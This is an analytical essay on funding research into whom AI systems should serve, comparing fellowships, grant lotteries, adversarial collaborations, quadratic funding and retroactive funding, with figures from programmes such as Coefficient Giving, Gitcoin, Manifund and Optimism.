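Longview's research fellowships require a doctorate in computer science, neuroscience, a related technical field, law, medicine or applied social science, with exceptions for equivalent research experience. A doctorate in philosophy doesn't qualify, though philosophers can apply for an applied grant or a career development fellowship instead. Longview may think the field already has enough philosophers and too few scientists, but the rule makes it harder for a moral philosopher to get time just to think.

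Longview's fellowships last one or two years and aren't tied to a project. It asks for research plans only to judge the applicant, so a fellow who decides that the original question was confused can switch to another. But applicants have to show that they understand how digital minds relate to existential risk from AI, which may be hard for someone sceptical of that risk. Longview also asks applicants what they would do without the money, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the difference it would make.

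Schmidt Sciences' *2026 Humanities and Artificial Intelligence Virtual Institute (HAVI) RFP* (2025) mostly seeks AI tools for humanities research, such as models that better handle historical sources and many languages. It also invites projects that use the humanities to improve AI. A philosopher's study of how people in different cultures justify duties to strangers might fit if an AI researcher co-led it, but a purely moral argument would have little chance of funding.

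OpenAI's programme dealt most directly with what AI should do. Its sample questions included how far an assistant should adapt to its user's tastes and when it should criticize public figures. Nearly 1,000 teams applied for the ten grants. One winner, the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked roughly 500 Americans what an assistant should consider when advising someone on a subject such as abortion. It then asked them which considerations they thought wiser.

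In January 2024 OpenAI announced a team to build on these experiments. In August 2025 the company published a survey that compared the views of about 1,000 people with its written rules for model behaviour, and it changed some rules where the two differed. Most research grants have less influence than this. But OpenAI had paid for methods of collecting people's views, and such methods are fairly easy to check. It also kept the decision about which views to adopt.

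### Large sums and few grantmakers

Every programme needs people who can recognize a good proposal, and they are in short supply. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, a recruitment post by team member Mendel (2025), is the source of the widely repeated figure that three people there handled more than $140 million in technical AI safety grants in 2025. Coefficient Giving's official job notice, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, also lists three grantmakers but forecasts more than $130 million, up from $40 million in 2024.

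The figure is therefore about right, though both amounts were forecast before the year ended. It slightly overstates how much money each team member handled, because generalist colleagues helped investigate large grants. Even so, $45 million per person is about $25,000 for every hour in a normal working year.

The sums have grown since. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $351 million in 2025 to a broader category that includes security and training new people, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It also makes decisions faster now. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, and a $10 million grant to start a mathematicians' institute took 12 days from the first conversation. It still names staff time as the main limit on its work.

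A shortage of staff makes large grants attractive to funders. The organization's biggest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. If a careful investigation takes 40 hours whatever the size of the grant, staff distribute $500,000 per hour of work on a $20 million grant and $2,500 per hour on a $100,000 fellowship. Research on whom AI should serve mostly needs fellowships, because philosophers need salaries and very little computing power, so its low cost makes it less attractive to a funder with few staff.

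The shortage of grantmakers also affects open calls. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a post recruiting for Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. It also says that the organization closed an open call so that its staff could spend more time designing projects and finding people to lead them. This may well produce better projects, but it removes one way for philosophers unknown to grantmakers to seek funding.

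One commenter on the post, who sometimes makes grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that staff were the limit. The commenter could immediately name five organizations able to use an extra $10 million, and pointed out that the fund hires temporary grantmakers for a month or two. Coefficient Giving replied that some organizations want to rely less on it, some would spend extra money on things below its standard, and others are waiting for an investigation. Only the last reason is a shortage of staff. Temporary grantmakers look like a good idea for values research, since a funder could hire a few ethicists for two months without asking them to give up their research.

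Much more money may arrive in 2027. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and about half of its staff take part in its donation programme. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion more. Most of these employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring. The seven founders have promised 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price (AsiaOne, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026), but the company's filing describes these pledges as revocable and not legally binding.

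Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI research, since many of the donors also care about global poverty or animal welfare. If a tenth of the staff's own $23 billion went to it over five years, funders would have to place an extra $460 million a year. If each grantmaker placed $45 million a year, that would take about ten more grantmakers, and far more if they made small grants. Funders could award some of the money through prizes with fixed targets, which take less staff time, but questions about values rarely have such targets.

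Grants funded by AI company staff may also be biased. A donor who still owns shares loses money if a rule that protects outsiders drives away customers. Even a sincere donor may therefore find a rule more persuasive if it costs the company less. Letting people without shares choose the grants would help, but it would also increase the demand for grantmakers.

### Easier applications, harder selection

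AI has made grant applications much easier to write, so reviewers have to spend still more time on them. The Research on Research Institute studied 12 funders and found that applications rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) reports that bids for the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships rose by 142%. Early figures for 2026 suggest even faster growth, according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded*.

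Writing tools can't explain all of the increased competition for grants. The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, about 60% more than the year before, and planned to make 373 awards. But the council had also let researchers apply for longer after their doctorate, as Think Ordo! (2026) points out in *Wissenschaft im Antragsmodus*. In Britain, tighter budgets have also increased competition, as Salmon (2026) explains in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*.

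The council's success rate fell from about 12% in 2025 to under 5%. Whatever the cause, this more than doubles the reviewing time needed for each award. If three reviewers each spend two hours on every application, a funder needs about 50 hours of reading per award at a 12% success rate and 120 hours at 5%.

Some funders have responded by capping applications. Since September 2025 the NIH has accepted no more than six applications a year from each lead researcher, with a few exceptions. Ohio State University's *NIH policy update* adds that the agency won't treat an application as original if AI substantially developed it. Research archives have the same problem, and Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* that the preprint server arXiv recently capped submissions from individuals. Caps limit how many applications each person can send, but they don't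 help when the extra applications come from many people applying for the first time.

Grant applications may also be getting more alike. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes a study of 5,700 confidential US proposals and 131,000 awards. The study linked the use of language models to more generic ideas that often repeated earlier projects. Researchers with less original ideas may use the models more, so the link alone doesn't prove that the models make proposals less original.

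Funders of normative research seem especially exposed to AI-written proposals. A biologist can support a proposal with early results, whereas a philosopher's proposal is mostly prose, which language models write well. Academica's *Adapting research grant applications to reduce applicant agentic AI use* reports that Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who study research funding, want funders to judge people and teams by their past performance instead of relying on written proposals. In ethics this would favour well-known people without showing that they are more likely to be right. A funder might learn more from a half-hour interview in which the applicant has to answer unexpected objections, though this takes scarce expert time.

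Funders have also started to use AI to screen applications. CRANE ran a cybersecurity call with money from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, and let an AI system reject half of the applications before anyone had read them (*AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, Times Higher Education, 2026). Researchers objected, and within two weeks CRANE agreed to reassess every application (*Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed*, Times Higher Education, 2026).

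Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, provides some evidence about how many good proposals could be lost by using language models to screen out applications. Six open-weight models scored 2,267 recent British applications. The best model's averaged scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average. Its correlation with a single reviewer was 0.19, not far below the 0.24 between two reviewers, but it did much worse at predicting the final panel's scores.

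If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 means that rejecting the half of applications that the model scores lowest would lose nearly a third of those that reviewers would rank in their top tenth. Rejecting only the lowest tenth would lose about 4% of them. The models in this study were small and are now old, so current ones may do better. Yusuf suggests using a model to find the weakest proposals or to replace one reviewer of several, which is sensible for most research. On moral questions, a funder would also need to check whether the model gives lower scores to views its developer rejects.

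### Drawing lots among good proposals

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide only whether each proposal is good enough, and the funder draws the winners at random from those that pass. Since reviewers can recognize weak proposals but barely agree on which are best, drawing at random probably loses little accuracy.

The most relevant trial is at the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences. In 2022 it began using a partial lottery to award its Small Research Grants, which are worth up to £10,000. The Academy reported that winners in the early lottery rounds came from a wider range of institutions and ethnic backgrounds than winners in previous years, though a change in who applied could explain some of the difference. The trial can't show whether the lottery led to better research, and the grants are too small to free a philosopher from teaching for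 a year.

A lottery has another advantage when the judges hold moral views. The nine-judge panel in the earlier example chose the majority's view 73% of the time, but if equal numbers of proposals from each side pass the threshold, a lottery gives each side half of the grants on average. Applicants whose work is good enough to pass also gain nothing by flattering the judges.

The judges can still be unfair when deciding which proposals pass the threshold. If they pass 80% of the proposals they agree with and 60% of the others, the favoured side gets 57% of the grants. This bias is smaller than under the panel vote, but the funder should publish pass rates for different kinds of view so that outsiders can see it.

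AI-written proposals are a more serious threat to the lottery design. If polished text is enough to pass, each extra application is another entry in the lottery, and people with a casual idea have the same odds as people who have worked on theirs for years. A funder would have to limit each person to one application and set a threshold that fluent writing alone can't meet.

A lottery can also produce a lopsided group of winners. A funder that wants to hear from several moral traditions could hold a separate draw for each, but it would then have to decide which traditions to include.

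### Long grants to people

Funders make fewer selections when each grant pays one researcher for five to seven years, with no fixed project. If choosing someone takes 40 hours, a seven-year grant requires about six hours of selection per year of research, compared with 40 for a one-year fellowship. The researcher also writes one application instead of seven. The comparison of Howard Hughes investigators with other biomedical scientists gives some reason to expect bolder work from such grants, although nobody has run a similar study on philosophers.

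Long grants may suit questions that aren't ready for a project proposal. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares a study of AI news systems in a little-studied language with one in English. The English project already has data and accepted measures, so a panel can reasonably call it more feasible, and the other language stays poorly studied. Similarly, a proposal to measure whether a model follows an existing rule will look more feasible than one to find out whether the rule is fair. A philosopher with five years of secure funding can start by asking whether the rule is fair.

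A bad choice wastes $1 million over several years, though, and in ethics the funder may never discover the mistake. The funder may also choose people whose opinions it likes and support them for years while they repeat those opinions. It could reduce this risk by supporting people who disagree with each other and holding one review halfway through each grant. The reviewers could ask a grantee's strongest critics whether the grantee had understood and answered their objections. Grantees could pass without changing any of their conclusions, but would probably fail if they had ignored all criticism.

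### Getting rival camps to agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and say beforehand which results would count against each side. This makes it harder for the losing side to explain away the result, because they have already accepted the test.

In the best-known recent example, the Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for experiments to test two theories of consciousness against each other. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays an important role. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect each other, and its supporters expect areas at the back of the brain to matter most.

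Supporters of integrated information theory and workspace theory agreed on the predictions, and researchers committed to neither theory collected the data. They recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at faces, objects and symbols, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. *Nature* published the results in 2025. Integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as a picture was visible, but they didn't. Workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity at the front when the picture disappeared, but this was mostly missing. Each theory also got some predictions right, and neither side abandoned its theory.

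The collaboration took about seven years and didn't settle the dispute, but it gave outsiders a clear list of failed predictions. A funder could also check whether the collaborators had delivered, because they had promised to run an agreed test and publish the result whichever way it went.

Even factual disputes about AI can be hard to test. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about existential risk from AI and 11 sceptics. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the risk by 2100 was still 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The two groups found few questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring them much closer, because much of their disagreement was about what would happen later.

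An adversarial collaboration can test the factual claims that each side of a normative dispute relies on. Suppose an assistant helps people write complaints about their neighbours but can't tell which complaints are unfair. One camp thinks harming an innocent neighbour is as bad as helping with a fair complaint is good, and the other thinks it is five times as bad. The first camp should let the assistant help if fewer than half of the complaints are unfair, and the second only if fewer than one in six are.

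The two camps could agree on how to identify unfair complaints, then count them in a large sample. Both would let the assistant help if 10% were unfair, and neither would if 60% were. In either case, a developer could act without resolving their moral disagreement. If 30% were unfair, the camps would agree on the facts but still want different rules.

The method can also test consistency. Before seeing new cases, each camp could write down its principle, and a neutral group could work out what the principle implies for each case. A camp that then rejected many of those verdicts would have to change its principle or explain the exceptions. But a consistent camp could still be wrong, and no experiment can show whether the neighbour's loss should count once or five times.

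## Quadratic funding and payment after the fact

In a grant programme, a small staff or a panel chooses what to fund. Under quadratic funding, a crowd of donors makes most of that choice. Under retroactive funding, judges choose what to fund only after the work exists.

### The formula

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed that a project should receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If the donations are c₁ to cₙ, the project receives

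F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots of their donations add up to 100, and the project receives the square of that sum, $10,000. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project receives $100. So a matching fund adds $9,900 to the first project and nothing to the second, although both raised the same amount from donors. But if the single donor posed as 100 people giving $1 each, the second project would receive $10,000 too.

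Most funders can't afford matches this large, so they scale them down. Suppose three projects each raise $100 in equal gifts, the first from 100 people, the second from ten and the third from one. Under the formula, their matches would be $9,900, $900 and $0. If the fund holds only $1,080, a tenth of the total, each project gets a tenth of its match: $990, $90 and $0. Most rounds also cap the share of the fund that one project can take.

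### Why the formula can be efficient

A public good has the right amount of funding when one more dollar would produce one dollar of total benefit. Ordinary donations usually fall far short of that amount. If 100 people benefit equally from a project, each stops giving once another dollar of funding is worth less than $1 to them, even though it would still be worth nearly $100 to the group.

The formula corrects this by making each gift count for more when many others give. Let S be the sum of the square roots. A small extra gift from someone who has already given c raises the project's funding by S/√c times the gift. If v is what one more dollar of project funding is worth to that donor, the donor keeps giving until

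v × S/√c = 1, which means v = √c/S.

Adding this up over all the donors gives S/S, or 1, so the donors stop giving when one more dollar for the project is worth exactly $1 to the group. With 100 equal donors, each extra cent one of them gives brings the project another dollar, so they keep giving until a dollar of funding is worth one cent to each.

Scaling down the match weakens this result. At a tenth of the full match, 100 equal donors stop giving when another dollar would be worth about $9 to the group, which is still much better than the $100 at which they would stop without a match.

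The proof assumes that donors know what a project is worth to them, act alone and care only about their own benefit. It also assumes that somebody covers the gap between what donors give and what projects receive, and that donors ignore that cost.

### Where the assumptions fail for research on values

A foundation could cover the gap for research on AI values, but the other assumptions look doubtful. A programmer who uses a free software library every day knows roughly what it is worth. Someone who donates to a study of whose wishes an AI assistant should follow may know that the question matters to them, but probably can't tell whether the study's argument will be good.

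Most of the people affected wouldn't donate. The neighbour in the earlier example may never learn that an assistant helped write the complaint to the landlord, and people who aren't born yet can't donate. The formula assigns all of them zero benefit. If everyone would gain equally from a fairer rule but only one person in 50 takes part, donors stop giving when another dollar would still bring $50 of benefit.

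People who do donate are probably thinking mostly of others, which violates the assumption of self-interest. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) proves that the formula gives a project too much when its donors also care about each other's benefits. In one example, two people want one project, a third person wants another, and a crowd donates out of sympathy with the third. As the crowd grows, the third person's project takes the entire matching fund, although it benefits fewer people.

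The absent neighbour may count only if sympathetic strangers donate on their behalf. But the money would then depend on how many such donors a group of outsiders has, which may have little to do with how badly AI assistants treat that group.

### Fake accounts, collusion and a new formula

Buterin and his colleagues calculated that, with matches at a tenth of the full amount, someone who poses as 20 donors to a sham project gets back twice what they put in. They concluded that quadratic funding can't get started unless the funder can check who the donors are.

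Collusion between real people is harder to detect but also harder to sustain. Suppose 100 people each put $1,000 into a sham project and split the proceeds of about $1 million, for a profit of $9,000 each. A member who secretly gives nothing saves $1,000 and loses only $199 of the payout, so the scheme tends to fail unless the members can check each other's contributions.

Two project owners can also agree to support each other. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) shows that with a full match, two owners who each split a donation equally between both projects double their money. An owner whose partner doesn't donate in return loses half of the donation. The same projects can return in every round, which gives both owners a reason to keep the agreement. People voting on rewards can make a similar trade. According to *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive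 Funding* (2025), two voters who trade support under a quadratic voting rule each gain about 41% more voting power.

Friends often back the same project, and these schemes are extreme versions of that. Buterin and colleagues noticed that quadratic funding is meant to help communities pay for things they share, but works properly only if its donors don't already have close ties.

Gitcoin, a platform that mostly funds open-source software for the cryptocurrency world, has the longest record of using the formula. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who ran funding rounds there, and six said the formula gave too much to the most popular projects. Donors didn't have time to read every description, so they gave to names they recognized. But one volunteer said that heavily advertised projects that delivered nothing tended to lose their supporters after a round or two.

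Miller and colleagues designed a replacement for the original formula, in which every pair of donors to a project adds to its match. Their formula uses pairs of groups instead, and counts only donors who belong to one group in the pair and not the other. Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so it treated everyone who gave to the same project as a group. In the published version, people who give to only one project add nothing to its match. The match grows when a project's donors also support other projects, and those projects differ from donor to donor.

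Of the 38 rounds after the change, 32 used the new formula or a blend of the two, and those rounds gave away about $4 million. The organizers' choices may be better evidence than the interviews, because they could have kept the old formula. All eight volunteers thought the new formula distributed money better, but half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. One also complained that it penalizes donors who independently reach the same conclusion about which projects are good. That would be a serious fault in a moral debate, where independent agreement is some of the best evidence.

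### What the rounds paid

| Round | Donors | Donations | Matching fund | Match per dollar donated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitcoin, autumn 2019 | 477 | $163,279 | $100,000 | $0.61 |
| Gitcoin, April 2025 | 9,991 | $95,278 | $600,000 | $6.30 |
| Stellar, August 2025 | 164 | $2,185 | $50,000 | $22.88 |
| Gitcoin developer tools, October 2025 | 1,028 | $29,739 | $200,000 | $6.73 |

The figures for 2019 come from Buterin's *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (2019). Four gifts made up nearly half of the money donated in that round. By 2025 donors were directing much more money with much smaller gifts. In the most extreme case, a round for projects on the Stellar payment network, Giveth's *Stellar Community Launch QF Round Results & Wrap-up* (2025) reports a median donation of $2.90, which means that a few hundred gifts determined how $50,000 was divided. At such ratios, creating even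 a handful of fake donors would be worthwhile.

Gitcoin therefore checks donors' identities and ignores gifts below $1. After the October 2025 round, staff found suspicious accounts that had passed the checks. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* reports that removing them made no practical difference, because the new formula had already given them little weight.

The money was fairly concentrated. In the April 2025 round, the top tenth of projects received about 45% of the match, according to Gitcoin (2026). In the developer-tools round that October, ten of the 55 projects reached the $10,000 cap and together took half of the fund. Gitcoin concluded that quadratic funding alone wasn't enough to reach the less visible layers of software infrastructure. In a smaller round, money had concentrated on analytics and other easily visible tools. Moral philosophy would probably have the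 same problem, since a careful paper about consent is less visible than an app that lets people vote on what an AI should do.

Gitcoin has since moved away from this kind of funding. In 2025 it closed the unit that made its grants software. At the end of that year, Gitcoin (2025) said it had $17 million left and wanted to invest in promising projects instead of only giving money away. It planned a single pilot round for spring 2026, mostly with other funders' money. By the middle of 2026 it was spending its own money on a consumer product meant to draw people from online to offline activities, according to its *Q2 2026 Budget Report* (2026). This seems better evidence that a matching fund is hard to refill than that the formula is wrong. Smaller groups still use the formula. The Tor Project, which makes privacy software, applied it to a campaign for ten projects in 2026.

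### A round for effective altruism projects

Manifund tried the original formula in 2024 on projects serving the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good. An anonymous donor provided $200,000. Under the rules in Manifund's *EA Community Choice*, members could each direct $100 to $800 of that money to projects they liked, and the formula then divided a $100,000 matching fund.

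Manifund's payment records list matching funds for 54 projects. The median project received about $480, while Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, received $24,628. The top five projects, roughly a tenth of the total, received 67% of the matching funds, compared with 45% for the top tenth in Gitcoin's April round. Gitcoin's newer formula may explain part of that gap, though the donors and projects were also very different. A 2025 conference on AI, animals and digital minds, probably the project closest to the question of whom AI should serve, received $1,795.

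A reader of Manifund's *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* doubted that the theorem applied, partly because participants couldn't keep the money. The doubt seems justified, because the proof relies on donors weighing a project against their own money. Someone with $600 to give away only weighs projects against each other, so their donations show which projects they prefer but not whether any is worth $600 to them. Participants could also give to projects they worked on, which favoured projects with many staff and volunteers.

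The round did get some people to look closely at the projects. In *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, a participant with $600 to allocate describes going through the list with a partner and publishing their notes on most of the projects. These notes could be more useful to a funder than the donations, because they include reasons.

### Paying for finished work

Manifund suggested that participants give according to how much they had already gained from a project, which made its round partly retroactive. Retroactive funding lets judges see the finished work, and it can pay more than the project cost. In notes for a talk, Manifund (2025) complained that grants are "budgeted to cost, not value", so a funder pays about the same for a year of work whether it is brilliant or dull.

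Optimism, which runs a network for cryptocurrency transactions, tried this on a much larger scale. It set aside 859 million of its own tokens, a fifth of the total, to reward work that had already benefited its network. Optimism's *Collective Year 3 Budget Update and Year 4 Budget Outlook* describes a round of 8 million tokens in October 2024 for people who had worked on the network's underlying software, and one of 2.4 million that December for people who had helped govern Optimism. Optimism then replaced occasional rounds with continuous rewards.

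Optimism reported that 48 finance projects took 51.7% of the money in the next set of rewards for applications. It classed a project as finance if users kept at least $1 million in it. A metric based on deposits or transactions can identify a busy finance application, but it would not detect a good argument about fairness.

Nobody knows how much useful work the rewards caused. Open Source Observer, a group that analyses data on open-source projects, found that activity had risen at most of the projects it studied, but it couldn't tell how much the rewards contributed because activity was rising on similar networks too. More than 50 projects made their code public to apply for the fourth round, so the prospect of payment changed some behaviour.

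In its *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8*, Optimism's budget board unanimously proposed up to 5 million tokens for the following season, and a vote to approve a new programme passed. But Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) reports that Optimism then paused the scheme and started no new programmes. It had committed less than a tenth of the tokens it had set aside, and expected to release none in the year to April 2027. Any future rewards would have to fit its current strategy of winning business customers and increasing use of its main network. COIN360 reported a token price of about $0.09 in 2026, more than 93% below the peak.

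Developers who had built something useful in the hope of a reward had no claim against Optimism, because it had never promised to buy their particular work. This is worse than the hold-up problem with a prize, because prize entrants can point to a published offer.

### Selling shares in a future reward

Impact certificates are supposed to get money to researchers before the reward arrives. Manifund gave an example in 2023, when it offered certificates on entries to Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews essay contest. Alice sells Bob 20% of her future winnings for $1,000, which values the whole essay at $5,000. If she wins $25,000, Bob gets $5,000 and she keeps $20,000. If she wins nothing, she still has the $1,000.

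Manifund offered to buy 5% of any serious entry for $50. The contest paid $225,000 for 135 entries, so 5% of an average entry's winnings was worth about $83. An author with an average chance who sold gave up about $33 in expected winnings in return for certainty, and one who expected to do well gave up far more. Only five essays got certificates, none of them by the eventual winners. In its review of the year, Manifund rated the experiment 2 out of 10 and noted that the investment came after the authors had done all the work.

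The contest also shows that a buyer can fail. It began as a project of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which shut down in late 2022. Open Philanthropy then set up a similar contest. Anyone who had bought a share in an essay before the collapse would have needed another funder to step in.

Certificates did better where investors knew the buyer. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, promised to reward projects on forecasting, a field he felt able to judge. Investors put in about $26,000, and Astral Codex Ten valued the results at roughly $21,000 to $31,000. Both figures exclude shares that the projects' founders had kept.

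A 2024 market had five possible final buyers and no criteria beyond their general goals. Manifund found that this made it harder for investors to guess how much a project might earn. Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects. All 12 had failed to win a direct grant from Alexander, which may also have discouraged investors. In another round that year, the best projects had raised no money in advance, so an ordinary prize would have worked as well. Manifund said it had become "less excited by impact certs" and hadn't yet found a case where they led to better funding decisions.

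### What an early investor has to predict

An investor in moral philosophy would have to estimate several probabilities. Suppose a philosopher needs $50,000 to spend a year studying whose wishes an AI assistant should follow, and a foundation is expected to pay $200,000 for an excellent answer in five years. The investor thinks there is a 40% chance that the work will be excellent, a 50% chance that the judges will recognize excellent work, and a 70% chance that the foundation will still be willing and able to pay. The chance of getting paid is 14%, so the whole certificate has an expected value of $28,000. An investor who wants a return of 8% a year would pay about $19,000 for it today, which is less than the philosopher needs.

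The philosopher therefore can't raise the $50,000, even though a 40% chance of producing something worth $200,000 gives the project an expected value of $80,000. To make the project possible, the foundation would have to offer about $525,000. It could reduce the uncertainty by putting the money in a locked account, naming its judges and publishing their verdicts on some older papers. But even if payment became certain and the chance of recognition rose to 60%, the certificate would sell for only about $33,000.

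An investor who doesn't know the judges' moral views could buy shares in papers on both sides. That would make the investor's income steadier, but it wouldn't raise the price of shares in either paper, because each paper would still have the same chance of losing. Investors would also still have an incentive to fund whatever the judges will probably like, so a philosopher looking for money would have to please investors who are guessing the views of judges who may not have been appointed yet.

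Markets could save some of the judges' time. *Deep Funding* describes a system in which traders bet on how much one piece of software depends on another, and a jury checks only a sample of the bets. Gitcoin used a version of it to distribute $350,000. On a moral question, though, such a market would estimate the jury's opinion using less of the jury's time, and there would be no reason to expect that opinion to be right.

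### Does waiting improve the verdict?

Some supporters of retroactive funding argue that judges should wait because they will have more information later, and future AI systems may have more still. Waiting does help with facts. After five years, a funder can see whether companies adopted a proposed rule, how often it stopped an assistant from helping with an unfair complaint, and what objections critics found.

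Even a modest improvement in judging could justify delaying payment. Suppose the funder earns 5% a year on the money while it waits, but a researcher with no savings wants 15% more for each year of delay. Over five years, this makes the same incentive about 58% more expensive for the funder. In the earlier model with two entrants, judges who pick the better entry 60% of the time would have to improve to about 66% to offset that extra expense. That seems achievable when the judges are uncertain about what will happen.

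It is much less clear that waiting helps judges with moral questions, because knowing the facts doesn't settle how much each one should count. In Gitcoin's April 2025 round, 61 voters divided rewards among 30 established projects by weighting measures such as growth and developer retention. The work was finished and the voters had the data, yet Gitcoin reports that the experts among them disagreed more about the weights than the general voters did.

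Later judges may also disagree with today's judges because attitudes have changed, even if nobody has learned anything new. The work they are judging may even have caused that change. Suppose AI companies adopt a rule that favours users over outsiders. After ten years of using assistants that follow it, people may see the rule as common sense. Developers might even have trained an AI judge to follow it. That judge could understand every argument better than any person alive today and still start out favouring the rule it is supposed to assess, because of how it was trained.

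A funder could test whether waiting helps by having two separate panels judge a set of essays now and two new panels judge the same essays in five years. If the later panels agreed with each other no more than the earlier ones had, waiting probably didn't help much. Greater agreement would be encouraging, but the funder would still have to check whether the judges cited new evidence and arguments or were just following the same fashion.

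Some normative research also loses its value during the years judges wait to assess it. Developers are already choosing how assistants treat outsiders, and a prize paid in 2036 can't support researchers while those choices are open. A funder could pay most of the money as a grant now and the rest later, once it knows the results.

### Choosing questions and judging answers

Counting supporters makes more sense for choosing which questions to study than for choosing between answers. People don't need philosophical training to know that they worry about an AI assistant helping their landlord or employer against them. A worry that many people share is worth studying, and a small group of grantmakers might have missed it.

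A funder could include people who aren't already interested in AI by choosing 2,000 people at random, whether or not they use an AI assistant, and giving each $100 to divide among a list of research questions. It could then use the quadratic formula to divide a larger fund based on their choices. Choosing the participants would make fake accounts almost impossible, and strangers would find it hard to collude. The funder would still have to write the list, or let the participants suggest questions first, and it would need somebody to represent future people.

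Equal budgets would also hide how strongly people feel. If 1,000 people give $1 each to one question and ten people give their full $100 to another, both questions raise $1,000, but the first gets about 110 times the match. The formula is meant to let a small group with a lot at stake make up for its size by giving more, but the $100 limit prevents this. The funder should set aside some money for questions that matter a lot to a few people, such as tenants who have lost their homes after a false complaint.

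Once researchers have produced answers, the number of supporters shows mainly which answer is popular. Suppose 60 people each give $10 to a philosopher who thinks an assistant should help with unfair but legal complaints, and 40 people each give $10 to one who thinks it shouldn't. The formula gives the first philosopher about 69% of the match, from 60% of the donors. The quality of their arguments doesn't affect this split, and the neighbours who would receive the complaints may not be among the donors.

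The newer formula has a slightly better claim here, because it favours answers supported by people who otherwise back different things. A rule that both tenants and landlords support may be easier to live under than one that only landlords like. This broader support is a reason to think people will accept the rule, which matters if companies are going to apply it to everyone. But donors from very different groups can also agree on a rule because it requires little of any of them, or because it harms only people outside their groups.
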